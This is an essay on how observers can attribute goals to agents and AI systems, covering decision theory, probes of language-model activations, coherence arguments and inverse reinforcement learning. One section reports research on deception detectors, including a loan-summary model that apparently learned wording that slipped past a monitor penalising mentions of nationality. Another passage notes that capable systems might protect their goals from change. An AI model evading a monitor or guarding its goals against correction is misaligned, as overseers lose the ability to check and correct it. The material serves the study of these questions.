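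One might reply that b is just p on another scale, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dietrich and List accept something like this for utility. If we double all of Anna's utilities and add five, most economists would say there is no fact about which set of numbers is right. But Dietrich and List insist that other differences are real even if choices do not reveal them. A mentalist therefore has to say which differences between two descriptions are differences in the agent. For Zynda's pair, the question might be whether anything in Anna does the extra subtraction before she compares her options.

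### What a mentalist accepts as evidence

Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen that is similar to the one about the guest who leaves the last apple on the tray. Sen's guest takes the medium apple when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small apple when there is no large one. He may have preferences over combinations of an apple and the tray it comes from, or he may be following a rule of politeness. We can state these two explanations so that they imply exactly the same choices.

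Dietrich and List think that one explanation can still be right and the other wrong. The two explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest, so they predict different answers if we ask him why he did it and he answers truthfully. They may also lead us to expect different behaviour in situations we have not yet observed. Dietrich and List would therefore add verbal reports, psychological data and some brain measurements to the record of choices.

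Process data, meaning records of how someone reaches a decision, can help where choices do not. For example, a record of eye movements could distinguish the shopper who splits her money between oranges and apples out of habit from one who compares baskets. Recordings from an animal's brain could show whether some signal tracks the value of a reward before the animal moves. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every activation, which is a number the network computes on the way to its output. They can also change activations and see what happens, which is especially useful for testing whether a goal causes behaviour.

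One can allow neural evidence without replacing beliefs and desires with brain processes. Dietrich and List argue, much as Dennett did with his Martian, that it is far easier to predict a cat's trip to the kitchen from its beliefs and desires than from its neurons. In their view, Gul and Pesendorfer give reasons to leave brains out of economics and mistake them for reasons to leave out minds as well.

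### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a formal test for whether a machine's inner states can count as beliefs that guide its actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and receives only signals about it. The observer knows how each input changes the machine's inner state, and which output each state produces. The observer then proposes an imagined world, a reward function, and a dictionary that translates every inner state into a set of probabilities about that world. The proposal has to meet two conditions:

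1. Whenever an input moves the machine from one inner state to another, the probabilities for the new state must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives.
2. In every state, the machine's output must be the best action for those probabilities and that reward function.

Biehl and Virgo work through an example based on a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The imagined world has two hidden states, which we can call A and B, and sends one of two signals. The machine's inner state is a number between 0 and 1, which the dictionary translates as the probability of A. Suppose it is 0.5. The machine then gives its second output, after which the world will be in A with a probability of 0.45. The second signal has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.6 in B, so if the machine receives it, Bayes' rule gives

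(0.45 × 0.1) ÷ (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12.

The machine's own rule moves its state from 0.5 to exactly 0.12. If the machine receives the first signal, both calculations give 0.648. The machine gives its first output when its state is below 0.1188 and its second output otherwise, and Sondik had shown that this is the best policy.

If the machine had moved to 0.3, the proposed reading would have been wrong, even though the next output would have been the same. The test can therefore rule out a reading that fits the machine's outputs so far. But it checks only whether the attributed beliefs are consistent, so a machine with thoroughly false beliefs can pass.

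But the test excludes little if the observer can choose any interpretation. The sceptic's recipe still works for a deterministic machine if we imagine a world that copies the machine's inner states, so that the machine is always certain which state this world is in.

Even a sensible reading of inner states does not exclude the toy with the table. The toy has to keep a record of the smells so far, and we can translate each record into the beliefs that a perfect reasoner would have after those smells. These beliefs update by Bayes' rule, so if the stored turns are the best ones, the toy passes the test under the same reading as an ideal mouse. A mentalist who denies that the toy wants cheese therefore needs more than a translation of its inner states. The test does not cover the effects of changing one table entry or suppressing an appetite.

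Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as one way to make the idea of an agent precise, and they don't claim that its assumptions are realistic. The definition requires an agent to apply Bayes' rule exactly and act optimally. An animal or a language model that only roughly does so would not qualify, so researchers who study such systems have used looser methods.

### Classifiers for goal-directed networks

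In an early attempt, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train classifiers that recognise goal-directed systems. They began with small artificial worlds and three ways of producing a policy:

- choose a policy completely at random;
- give every step a random reward, then find a policy that is close to optimal for those rewards;
- do the same, but give rewards to only a few steps.

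They regard policies of the third kind as the most goal-directed, because an agent whose rewards are rare has to look further ahead. They train a classifier on examples of two kinds of policy to estimate the probability q that a policy is of the more goal-directed kind. If the two kinds are equally common, the policy's goal-directedness is q ÷ (1 − q). For example, if q is 0.8, the score is 4.

Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of the model on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. Learning from few tokens corresponded to receiving rare rewards. They then trained a classifier on these copies' activations and tested it on copies that had learned from a different set of problems. The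 classifier placed the one-token, ten-token and all-token models in the right order, and identified the all-token models with over 70% accuracy.

This shows that the type of training leaves traces in a network that carry over from one set of problems to another, but not that these traces are goals. The one-token models also received much less information from each solution, and the classifier may have detected some effect of that. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that if they assume a certain kind of training produces goal-directed systems, they assume what they set out to test.

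One of their own checks supports this doubt. They had trained other classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi, without using activations. They took working policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxis got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same scores as before.

### Decoding a language model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes and looked for more specific contents inside the model. They gave it text maps of between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares and recorded its activations. They then trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict from the activations what was on each square. They could check the probes' answers against the maze without interpreting the model's behaviour.

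A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 maps. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations identified 39.1% on the same maps. The neural network was imprecise about walls and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. But even on the largest maps, its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

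Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded map. A model with a false belief about the maze can make a move that is wrong in the real maze but right according to that belief. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many errors came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

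The real maze, however, explained the moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

| Size of map | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

If the decoded map were exactly what the model believed, and the model acted on it, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map leaves out the model's uncertainty, because it keeps only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. But if a move counts as optimal when it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates cannot lower the figure. A fairer comparison would use the same number of positions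 chosen at random near the real ones.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once. A probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations after the reasoning. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The earlier activations gave better predictions of the first five moves together, with 7.3% correct against 0.1% for guessing. That baseline is rather low, since routes often continue in a straight line and a probe could learn this without decoding any plan. However, giving the probe more layers did not consistently improve its predictions, which suggests that it was not simply solving the maze itself.

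These results don't show that the model uses the information the probes found. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model relied on the replaced activations, its moves should have changed. Replacing activations in all layers at once did change the moves, but only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect. Earlier work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello did find a representation of the board that influenced the model's output.

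Knowing where a goal is also differs from wanting to reach it, since a model instructed to avoid the goal square would need to represent its position too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to read a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or expecting something to be the case. His long-term challenge is "thought logging", a running record of all a system's relevant attitudes. Each entry would have to include both a proposition, such as "the agent reaches the goal square", and the system's attitude to it.

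Arghal and colleagues cite Chalmers as an influence, but they decoded something closer to beliefs and plans than to desires. The useless keys show why desires matter. When two routes were equally short and one passed such a key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A probe for the key's position could show that the model had noticed the key, but not that the model wanted it.

### Where the labels come from

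To train a probe for desires, we would need examples in which we already know what a system wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* for detectors of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A researcher who labels an example as deceptive makes a claim about the system's beliefs and goals, and usually has to infer them from its behaviour.

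The simplest example Smith and colleagues give is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They describe a similar case with a language model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of wording. A probe trained on such cases will reproduce whichever label the researcher chose.

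Prompts can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. When one set of test prompts had Google's model Gemini play a character, it usually stopped as soon as the experimenters told it to. But when they used a plausible prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who called it a lie would be training the probe on a wrong label.

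One possible remedy is to take the label from what a model writes while reasoning. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models that state their intention to deceive, but a detector trained this way might recognise only deception that the model has put into words. Another remedy is to train a chosen belief into the model, but researchers must then check that the model holds it, using the same behavioural methods as before.

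A mentalist can reply that instruments in other sciences started out in the same position. People first checked thermometers against things that plainly felt hot or cold, and later trusted them where touch was unreliable. Some cases of wanting are fairly clear too. An experimenter can see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical, or put a model through many variations of one situation, and use only the cases in which all the evidence agrees. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. They object that nobody can yet check whether a detector trained on simple cases works on harder ones, because checking requires reliable labels for the hard cases too, but they do not claim that it must fail there.

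Smith and colleagues share Dennett's view of belief, on which a probe can't override a complete and successful behavioural account. Dietrich and List would say it can, because they distinguish a mental state from the evidence for it.

### How specific a goal the probe can find

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not settle how specific its goal is. A researcher who trains a probe has to choose examples of the goal and hope that the probe picks out the intended goal in new cases.

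Suppose we train a probe on recordings from mice that only ever find cheese behind the left door. "Wants the cheese on the left" and "wants any cheese" give every recording the same label, so we can't tell from the probe's accuracy which goal it has learned to detect. We could add trials with cheese behind the middle door only, but then the mice's behaviour alone would distinguish the two goals.

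The probe could still be useful once those trials have shown which mice want any cheese. We can look for a difference between their recordings and those of the other mice, then test that difference in a maze where both kinds turn left. If altering the activity behind it makes a mouse stop caring which piece of cheese it gets, we have evidence about its goal that we could not have got from its turns in that maze.

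Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions may have no answer even then. A mouse that has never encountered cream cheese may have no state that determines whether cream cheese would satisfy its goal. Mentalists can accept this, because they claim only that the mouse has a goal, which may be less specific than the words we use to describe it. But they must give up the idea that every difference between two descriptions of a goal corresponds to a difference inside the mouse.

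## How limits on the permitted goals make the claim testable

Consistency tests, prediction scores and probes all require first deciding what the agent might care about. If an observer counts everything that happens as part of the outcome, any behaviour can be optimal, so a test needs some limit on what may count. The four views disagree about where that limit comes from and who may set it.

### The second-largest slice

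In another version of Amartya Sen's example of the polite guest, the guest wants cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest slice. If the plate holds slices of 100 and 150 grams, he takes the smaller one. If the host adds a 200-gram slice before the guest chooses, the guest takes the 150-gram slice. As with the apples, no single ranking fits both choices.

The conflict disappears if the outcome includes manners. Suppose each gram is worth one point to the guest and taking the biggest slice costs him 70 points. The slices on the first plate are then worth 100 and 80 points, and those on the second are worth 100, 150 and 130, so he takes the best option both times. This description also predicts that, from a new plate with only slices of 100 and 200 grams, he will take the bigger one, which is worth 130 points.

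Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This applies to GARP, because a shopper fails a GARP test only if we assume that she cares about how much fruit she gets and not, for example, about which stall she buys it from.

### Broome's requirements of indifference

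The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in the 1970s that we can always interpret outcomes so that a person's choices obey the axioms of rational choice, if nothing constrains how we interpret them. The philosopher John Broome used this point against a popular view of rationality in his 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* A moderate Humean, in his terms, thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational but that no single preference is, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

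In Broome's example, a man called Maurice is choosing a holiday. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between Rome and staying home, he stays home, because sightseeing bores him. But between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

These choices form a cycle, unless staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. If they are different, Maurice can rank his four outcomes without contradiction, from best to worst: home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains. Philosophers call distinguishing outcomes this way reindividuation. As Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Broome warned that it can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.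 Anybody can defend any cycle this way, so the moderate Humean ends up allowing every combination of preferences.

Broome's remedy is to add rational requirements of indifference. We may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care which offer he refused, his choices are consistent. If his only reason were that one of the offers came in a blue envelope, rationality would presumably require him to be indifferent, and his cyclic choices would then be inconsistent.

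This remedy requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide what is worth caring about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies on the Humean's behalf that standard decision theory takes the description of a problem as given. The theory assumes that the description contains everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether it is legitimate. That may be enough to defend the Humean position, but an observer who wants to test a goal attribution still has to get a description from somewhere.

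I don't think the observer needs Broome's judgement to get one, however.

To call Maurice irrational, we must claim that he ought to be indifferent between staying at home with and without having refused a mountaineering trip, but to test a claim about his goals, we need only assume that he is indifferent, and an experiment can show that assumption to be false. Before Maurice chooses between home and the mountains, we could let him pay a small sum to have the mountaineering offer withdrawn. If refusing the mountains is what bothers him, he should pay, because he can then stay at home without having refused anything. If he just prefers mountaineering to staying at home, he should keep his money. The experiment fails if he also thinks it cowardly to avoid the offer.

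### Two rooms

A small example shows how much a limit can exclude. A robot moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or switch, and it always switches. If the reward function may score actions, a reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying easily explains this behaviour, because always switching is then the only best policy.

Now suppose that the reward may depend only on which room the robot is in. Let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0, and let each step count for 0.9 times as much as the step before. If the robot starts in A and stays there for ever, it earns 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If it starts in A and always switches, it earns 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so always switching is not optimal. The same argument applies with the rooms reversed if B is worth more. If the rooms are worth the same, every behaviour is optimal, including always switching.

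| Policy | Rewards on rooms that make it the only best policy |
|---|---|
| Always switch | None |
| Always stay | None |
| Go to A and stay there | Any that value A above B |
| Go to B and stay there | Any that value B above A |

The claim that the robot prefers one room to the other therefore rules out two of the four policies. With more rooms, it rules out far more. If there are ten rooms and the robot can go from any of them to any other, it has ten billion possible policies of this kind. Only ten of them can be the single best policy, one for each possible favourite room.

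A defender can avoid this refutation by counting "in A, having just arrived" and "in A, having stayed" as different states. A reward for having just arrived then makes always switching the only best policy again. Such a goal may be reasonable, since a person who walks back and forth between two villages may simply like walking. But the claim that the robot has this goal is a different hypothesis from the one its behaviour refuted.

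### Kalman's test for controllers

Engineers met the same problem in the 1960s. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler wanted to work out what people optimise when they operate a control system. They noted that if any cost function is allowed, every controller is optimal for some cost function, even an unstable controller. They therefore adopted limits from a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman, who considered only linear systems and quadratic cost functions.

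In the simplest case, x is how far something has drifted from where it should be, and u is the correction that the controller applies:

dx/dt = ax + u, with u = −kx.

If a is above zero, the drift grows by itself, and the controller brings it back to zero only if k is greater than a. We now ask whether the controller minimises a cost of the form

∫ (qx² + u²) dt, with q at least 0,

where q is the importance of the drift relative to the effort of correcting it. If x starts at 1, it shrinks as e^(−(k − a)t), and the total cost is (q + k²) ÷ 2(k − a). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

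q = k(k − 2a).

Since q can't be negative, k has to be at least 2a. (If k is exactly 2a, q is zero, and the controller is the cheapest only among those that bring x back to zero.)

Suppose a is 1 and k is 1.5. The controller works, because 1.5 is greater than 1, but it isn't optimal for any permitted cost. Its cost is q + 2.25, whereas a controller with k = 2 has a cost of q/2 + 2, which is lower for every q of zero or more. The gentler controller also uses more effort, because the drift lasts longer. The formula would require q to be −0.75, which would reward drift, and the best policy would then be to do nothing and let the drift grow for ever.

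The value of a single number, k, is therefore enough to refute the claim that the controller minimises some cost in this family, even though the family has infinitely many members. Kalman also showed that a controller passes his test only if its feedback reduces the effects of variations in the system's components. Engineers want that property, so they have a reason to choose these limits that doesn't depend on the controller under test.

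The result depends on the exact form of the cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also include a term that multiplies x by u, every linear system with this kind of feedback is optimal. For k = 1.5, one such cost is (u + 1.5x)². It is zero when the controller follows its actual policy, u = −1.5x, and positive otherwise, so it is another utility function built from the policy.

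How much the claim rules out also depends on the system being controlled. If a is negative, the drift dies away by itself. Then k(k − 2a) is positive for every k above zero, so any controller that pushes in the right direction passes the test. The simplest model of a human operator in Obermayer and Muckler's report is of this type. For such a model, an observer can still test whether the operator has the same q under different conditions, just as two observations can refute a constant ratio between x and y. Obermayer and Muckler found little consistency in their results, but they usually had only one subject for each condition.

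In more complicated tasks, some operators failed outright. All eight models that Obermayer and Muckler took from one set of experiments needed a negative weight on one variable. The two did not conclude that these operators were optimising nothing, because the operators might have been minimising the size of their errors rather than the square, and the calculation had ignored reaction times. The operators might also have been responding to something the fitted models left out. In one case, Obermayer and Muckler made the negative weight disappear by supposing that the operator responded to one more variable. This resembles adding manners to the slices of cake, and it can likewise be checked, by going back to the recordings to see whether the operator did respond to that variable.

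### Coherence arguments

The choice between states and whole histories is central to a dispute about advanced AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that an agent which avoids needless losses will act as an expected-utility maximiser. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is the best-known statement of this "coherence argument".

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to go back to San Francisco. She is $150 poorer and back where she started. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the general argument. It relies on a theorem that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if its preferences between prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, satisfy four axioms:

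- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** This is the condition that Anna's cycle of coffee, tea and juice violated.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

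The argument's two premises are that a trader could lead any agent that violates an axiom into a guaranteed loss, and that advanced AI systems will not be vulnerable to such trades. Bales adds a third, that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Without this premise, the argument would have no practical use.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but argues that Shah has missed an important connection between coherence and goals. His first premise holds because he allows utility functions over whole histories. The traveller may value histories in which she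 goes round in a circle, in which case she has lost nothing she wanted to keep.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo asks whether a limit on the permitted goals would save the argument. If utilities may attach only to states of the world at a single moment, the traveller looks incoherent, for the same reason that no assignment of rewards to rooms explains the robot that always switches. Ngo has three objections to this limit.

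First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo gives this objection little weight for very capable systems, which would have reason to protect their goals from change.

His second objection is that the limit excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied if he played only the last note and falsely believed he had played the rest.

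Ngo's third objection is that the limit doesn't exclude anything if we take it literally. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories, so she never returns to the same state. Likewise, Anna never faces the same option twice if the date counts as part of the option. We ignore such differences in everyday life, but no coherence theorem determines which ones an agent may care about. Ngo concludes that the limit has to depend on what people find important, and that we would do better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that it is subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the main point.

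Ngo's conclusion is too pessimistic if we only want to test a stated hypothesis. Like a hypothesis about the weather, the hypothesis that she cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has depends on a human choice of categories. But once we have stated it, her third ticket refutes it, whatever we think is important. Ngo's objection does show that we can't get the categories from the theorems.

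Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, bases the limit on the preferences and beliefs that the agent actually has. She argues that coherence concerns these, so an outsider's ability to rationalise a system's behaviour doesn't make the system coherent. If the traveller wants only to be in the right city and keep her money, she is wasting $150, even if somebody else can write down a utility function that fits her circular trip. The traveller then has an incentive to become more coherent, and Grace thinks that such incentives push agents towards goal-directed behaviour. This answer is open to a mentalist but not to a revealed preference theorist, because it takes the agent's real preferences as given before looking at the choices.

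### What survives of the argument

Bales rejects the argument for a different reason. Even if everyone agrees on the outcomes, nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a certain loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather keep B than accept any gamble that might end in C, however unlikely. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to swap a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C for a certain A. It will also pay a penny if the chance of C is 0.1%, or one in a billion. That may be foolish, but each penny removes some risk of C, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

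Completeness is also in dispute. Suppose Anna can't rank coffee against tea, and adding a biscuit to the coffee wouldn't settle the matter, so she isn't indifferent. She might swap coffee and a biscuit for tea, then the tea for plain coffee, losing the biscuit. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her past trades as well as her current options. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that incomplete preferences need not make an AI system exploitable. One critic answered that the theorems are real and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour.

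According to Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales also denies that AI systems are bound to avoid exploitation, and that we could predict what they would do just from knowing that they maximise expected utility. Bales himself recommends using several models of advanced AI, and thinks that how a system makes decisions sometimes matters less than what sort of goals, if any, it is likely to develop. For example, we can't predict whether the traveller will buy another ticket just from knowing that she maximises expected utility, but if we also know that she cares only about her money and which city she is in, we can predict that she will stop travelling when she reaches her favourite.

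## Whether behaviour can separate goals from mistakes

The traveller's third ticket refutes the claim that she cares only about her money and which city she is in, provided she doesn't make mistakes. If she may have misread the map, she could have that goal and be pursuing it badly. So an observer who wants to test a goal attribution has to assume limits on the mistakes an agent can make as well as on the goals it can have.

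A chess player who keeps losing may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Suppose he has three moves, which would give him an 80%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning, and he plays the third. That is the worst move if he wants to win and the best if he wants to lose.

If a chess player makes the worst of three possible moves in 20 positions in a row, he is almost certainly not choosing at random, because a random player would do that only about once in 3.5 billion attempts. But he may still want to win. If he believes that getting checkmated wins the game, he will choose the same moves as an expert who wants to lose. Someone who always makes the second-best of the three moves could be a mediocre player who wants to win, a mediocre player who wants to lose, or an expert who wants an even game.

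### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a decision rule as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They imagine an observer who knows a person's complete policy and how the environment responds to every action, and who can therefore predict everything the person will do. The observer must still split the policy into a decision rule and a reward function. They call a pair compatible if it produces the policy.

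Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some decision rule turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the rule can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Probabilities don't help unless the observer makes assumptions about decision rules. Suppose each player always makes either the best or the worst move for his goal, and the observer starts out thinking that winning and losing are equally likely goals. If she also thinks that 90% of players, whatever their goal, make the best moves for it, then seeing a player make the worst move for winning makes it 90% likely that he wants to lose. If she thinks that only half of them do, the probability stays at 50%. Another hundred such moves would change neither figure, because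 a player who wants to lose and makes the best moves for that goal plays the same way as one who wants to win and makes the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

They describe three "degenerate" pairs that are compatible with any policy. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a helper tried to maximise the reward function for the chess player.

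| Decision rule | Reward function | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Copy his moves, blunders included |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Make any move except his |
| Make these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

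In the first pair, he is perfectly rational and gets a reward for each step, as in the sceptic's recipe. In the second, he is perfectly anti-rational, so every move is a mistake that loses him a point. In the third, he has no goal, so his moves are neither right nor wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure the harm a helper could do. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the helper follows. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AI systems with corrupted reward signals. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

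The reason is that every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Under the R with the widest gap, D, between the best and worst totals that any policy could earn, the helper's total lies within that gap. Its distance from the top is its regret if the person's reward function is R, and its distance from the bottom is its regret if the reward function is −R. The two distances add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. If one move is worth 1 and another −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which, tossing a coin limits its expected regret to half the maximum, while confidently picking the wrong sign gives it the full maximum.

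NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of an earlier draft. The third reviewer thought this part contained little new, because the earlier theorem already covered it, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of something as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then argue as follows:

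1. A short extra program can get the policy from any compatible pair, by applying the decision rule to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short extra program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy. For the third pair, it only has to add a reward of zero.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

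Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, and each of these extra programs takes at most 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a pair of decision rule and reward function from its reverse. For any decision rule p, let −p be the rule that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then −p combined with −R produces the same policy as p combined with R. For example, a player who wants to win and picks the best move for winning behaves the same as one who wants to lose and picks the worst move for losing. A program for one pair is about as long as a program for the other.

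The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed in which the true pair takes a single digit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra programs are short. The third reviewer complained that the draft set no upper limit on their length. The limit matters because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the usual simplicity prior. In the example, a degenerate pair could be 200 bits longer than the simplest pair, and so 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. Occam's razor would then be enough to identify the true pair if it were the simplest.

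So the argument also needs the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it partly by pointing out that human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong adds that goals and errors together contain more information than behaviour does. If Anna pays $12 for chocolates, her policy contains only the price. A pair also has to specify whether she values them at $9 and overpaid by $3, or values them at $11 and overpaid by $1.

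People's judgements of rationality also vary, which suggests that a "reasonable" pair reflects the judge as well as the agent. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which gamble is rational after hearing an argument. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer a reasonable pair from behaviour.

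Despite these arguments, the true pair could be very complex and still be part of the shortest program for the policy. A table of a chess program's moves in every position would be impossibly long, but a modest amount of code can generate them all by scoring positions and searching for the best score. If that code is the shortest program for the policy, even the rule that supposedly ignores rewards has to contain the scores and the search to produce the moves. The degenerate pairs are then slightly longer versions of the true one. The extra information in the true pair doesn't prevent it from being part of the shortest program, because a short program can specify things that its output leaves open.

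Whether people resemble the chess program is an empirical question. The first reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans. The third accepted the authors' explanation of why the true pair should be complex, and raised the paper's rating. Even if people do resemble the chess program, we cannot use simplicity to determine whether they choose the highest score or reverse the signs of the scores and choose the lowest.

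Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One could count running time as well as length, but the rule that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the decision rule doesn't obviously help either, since each degenerate pair keeps one of the two as simple as possible. Some people suggested making both about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could meet that requirement.

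### Why more environments do not help

An observer who knows that an agent is rational can learn much more about its goal from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why such an agent's reward function may remain unknown. The first is that changing the reward's units or adding a constant to it never affects behaviour, an ambiguity they regard as harmless. The second is that two goals may lead to the same behaviour in one experiment but different behaviour elsewhere.

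They give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is far away and y is near, an agent that values y enough will go to y instead.

If the experimenter can redesign the environment completely, a few experiments are enough to find the value of every state. With 64 states, the experimenter pairs them up and lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to its partner. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state, so six experiments find the best and six more find the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If it would rather stay than accept a 60% chance of the best, the state is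 worth at least 0.6 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Seven rounds of adjusting the odds fix every value to within 0.01, for a total of 19 experiments. The method can't detect an agent that is indifferent between all states.

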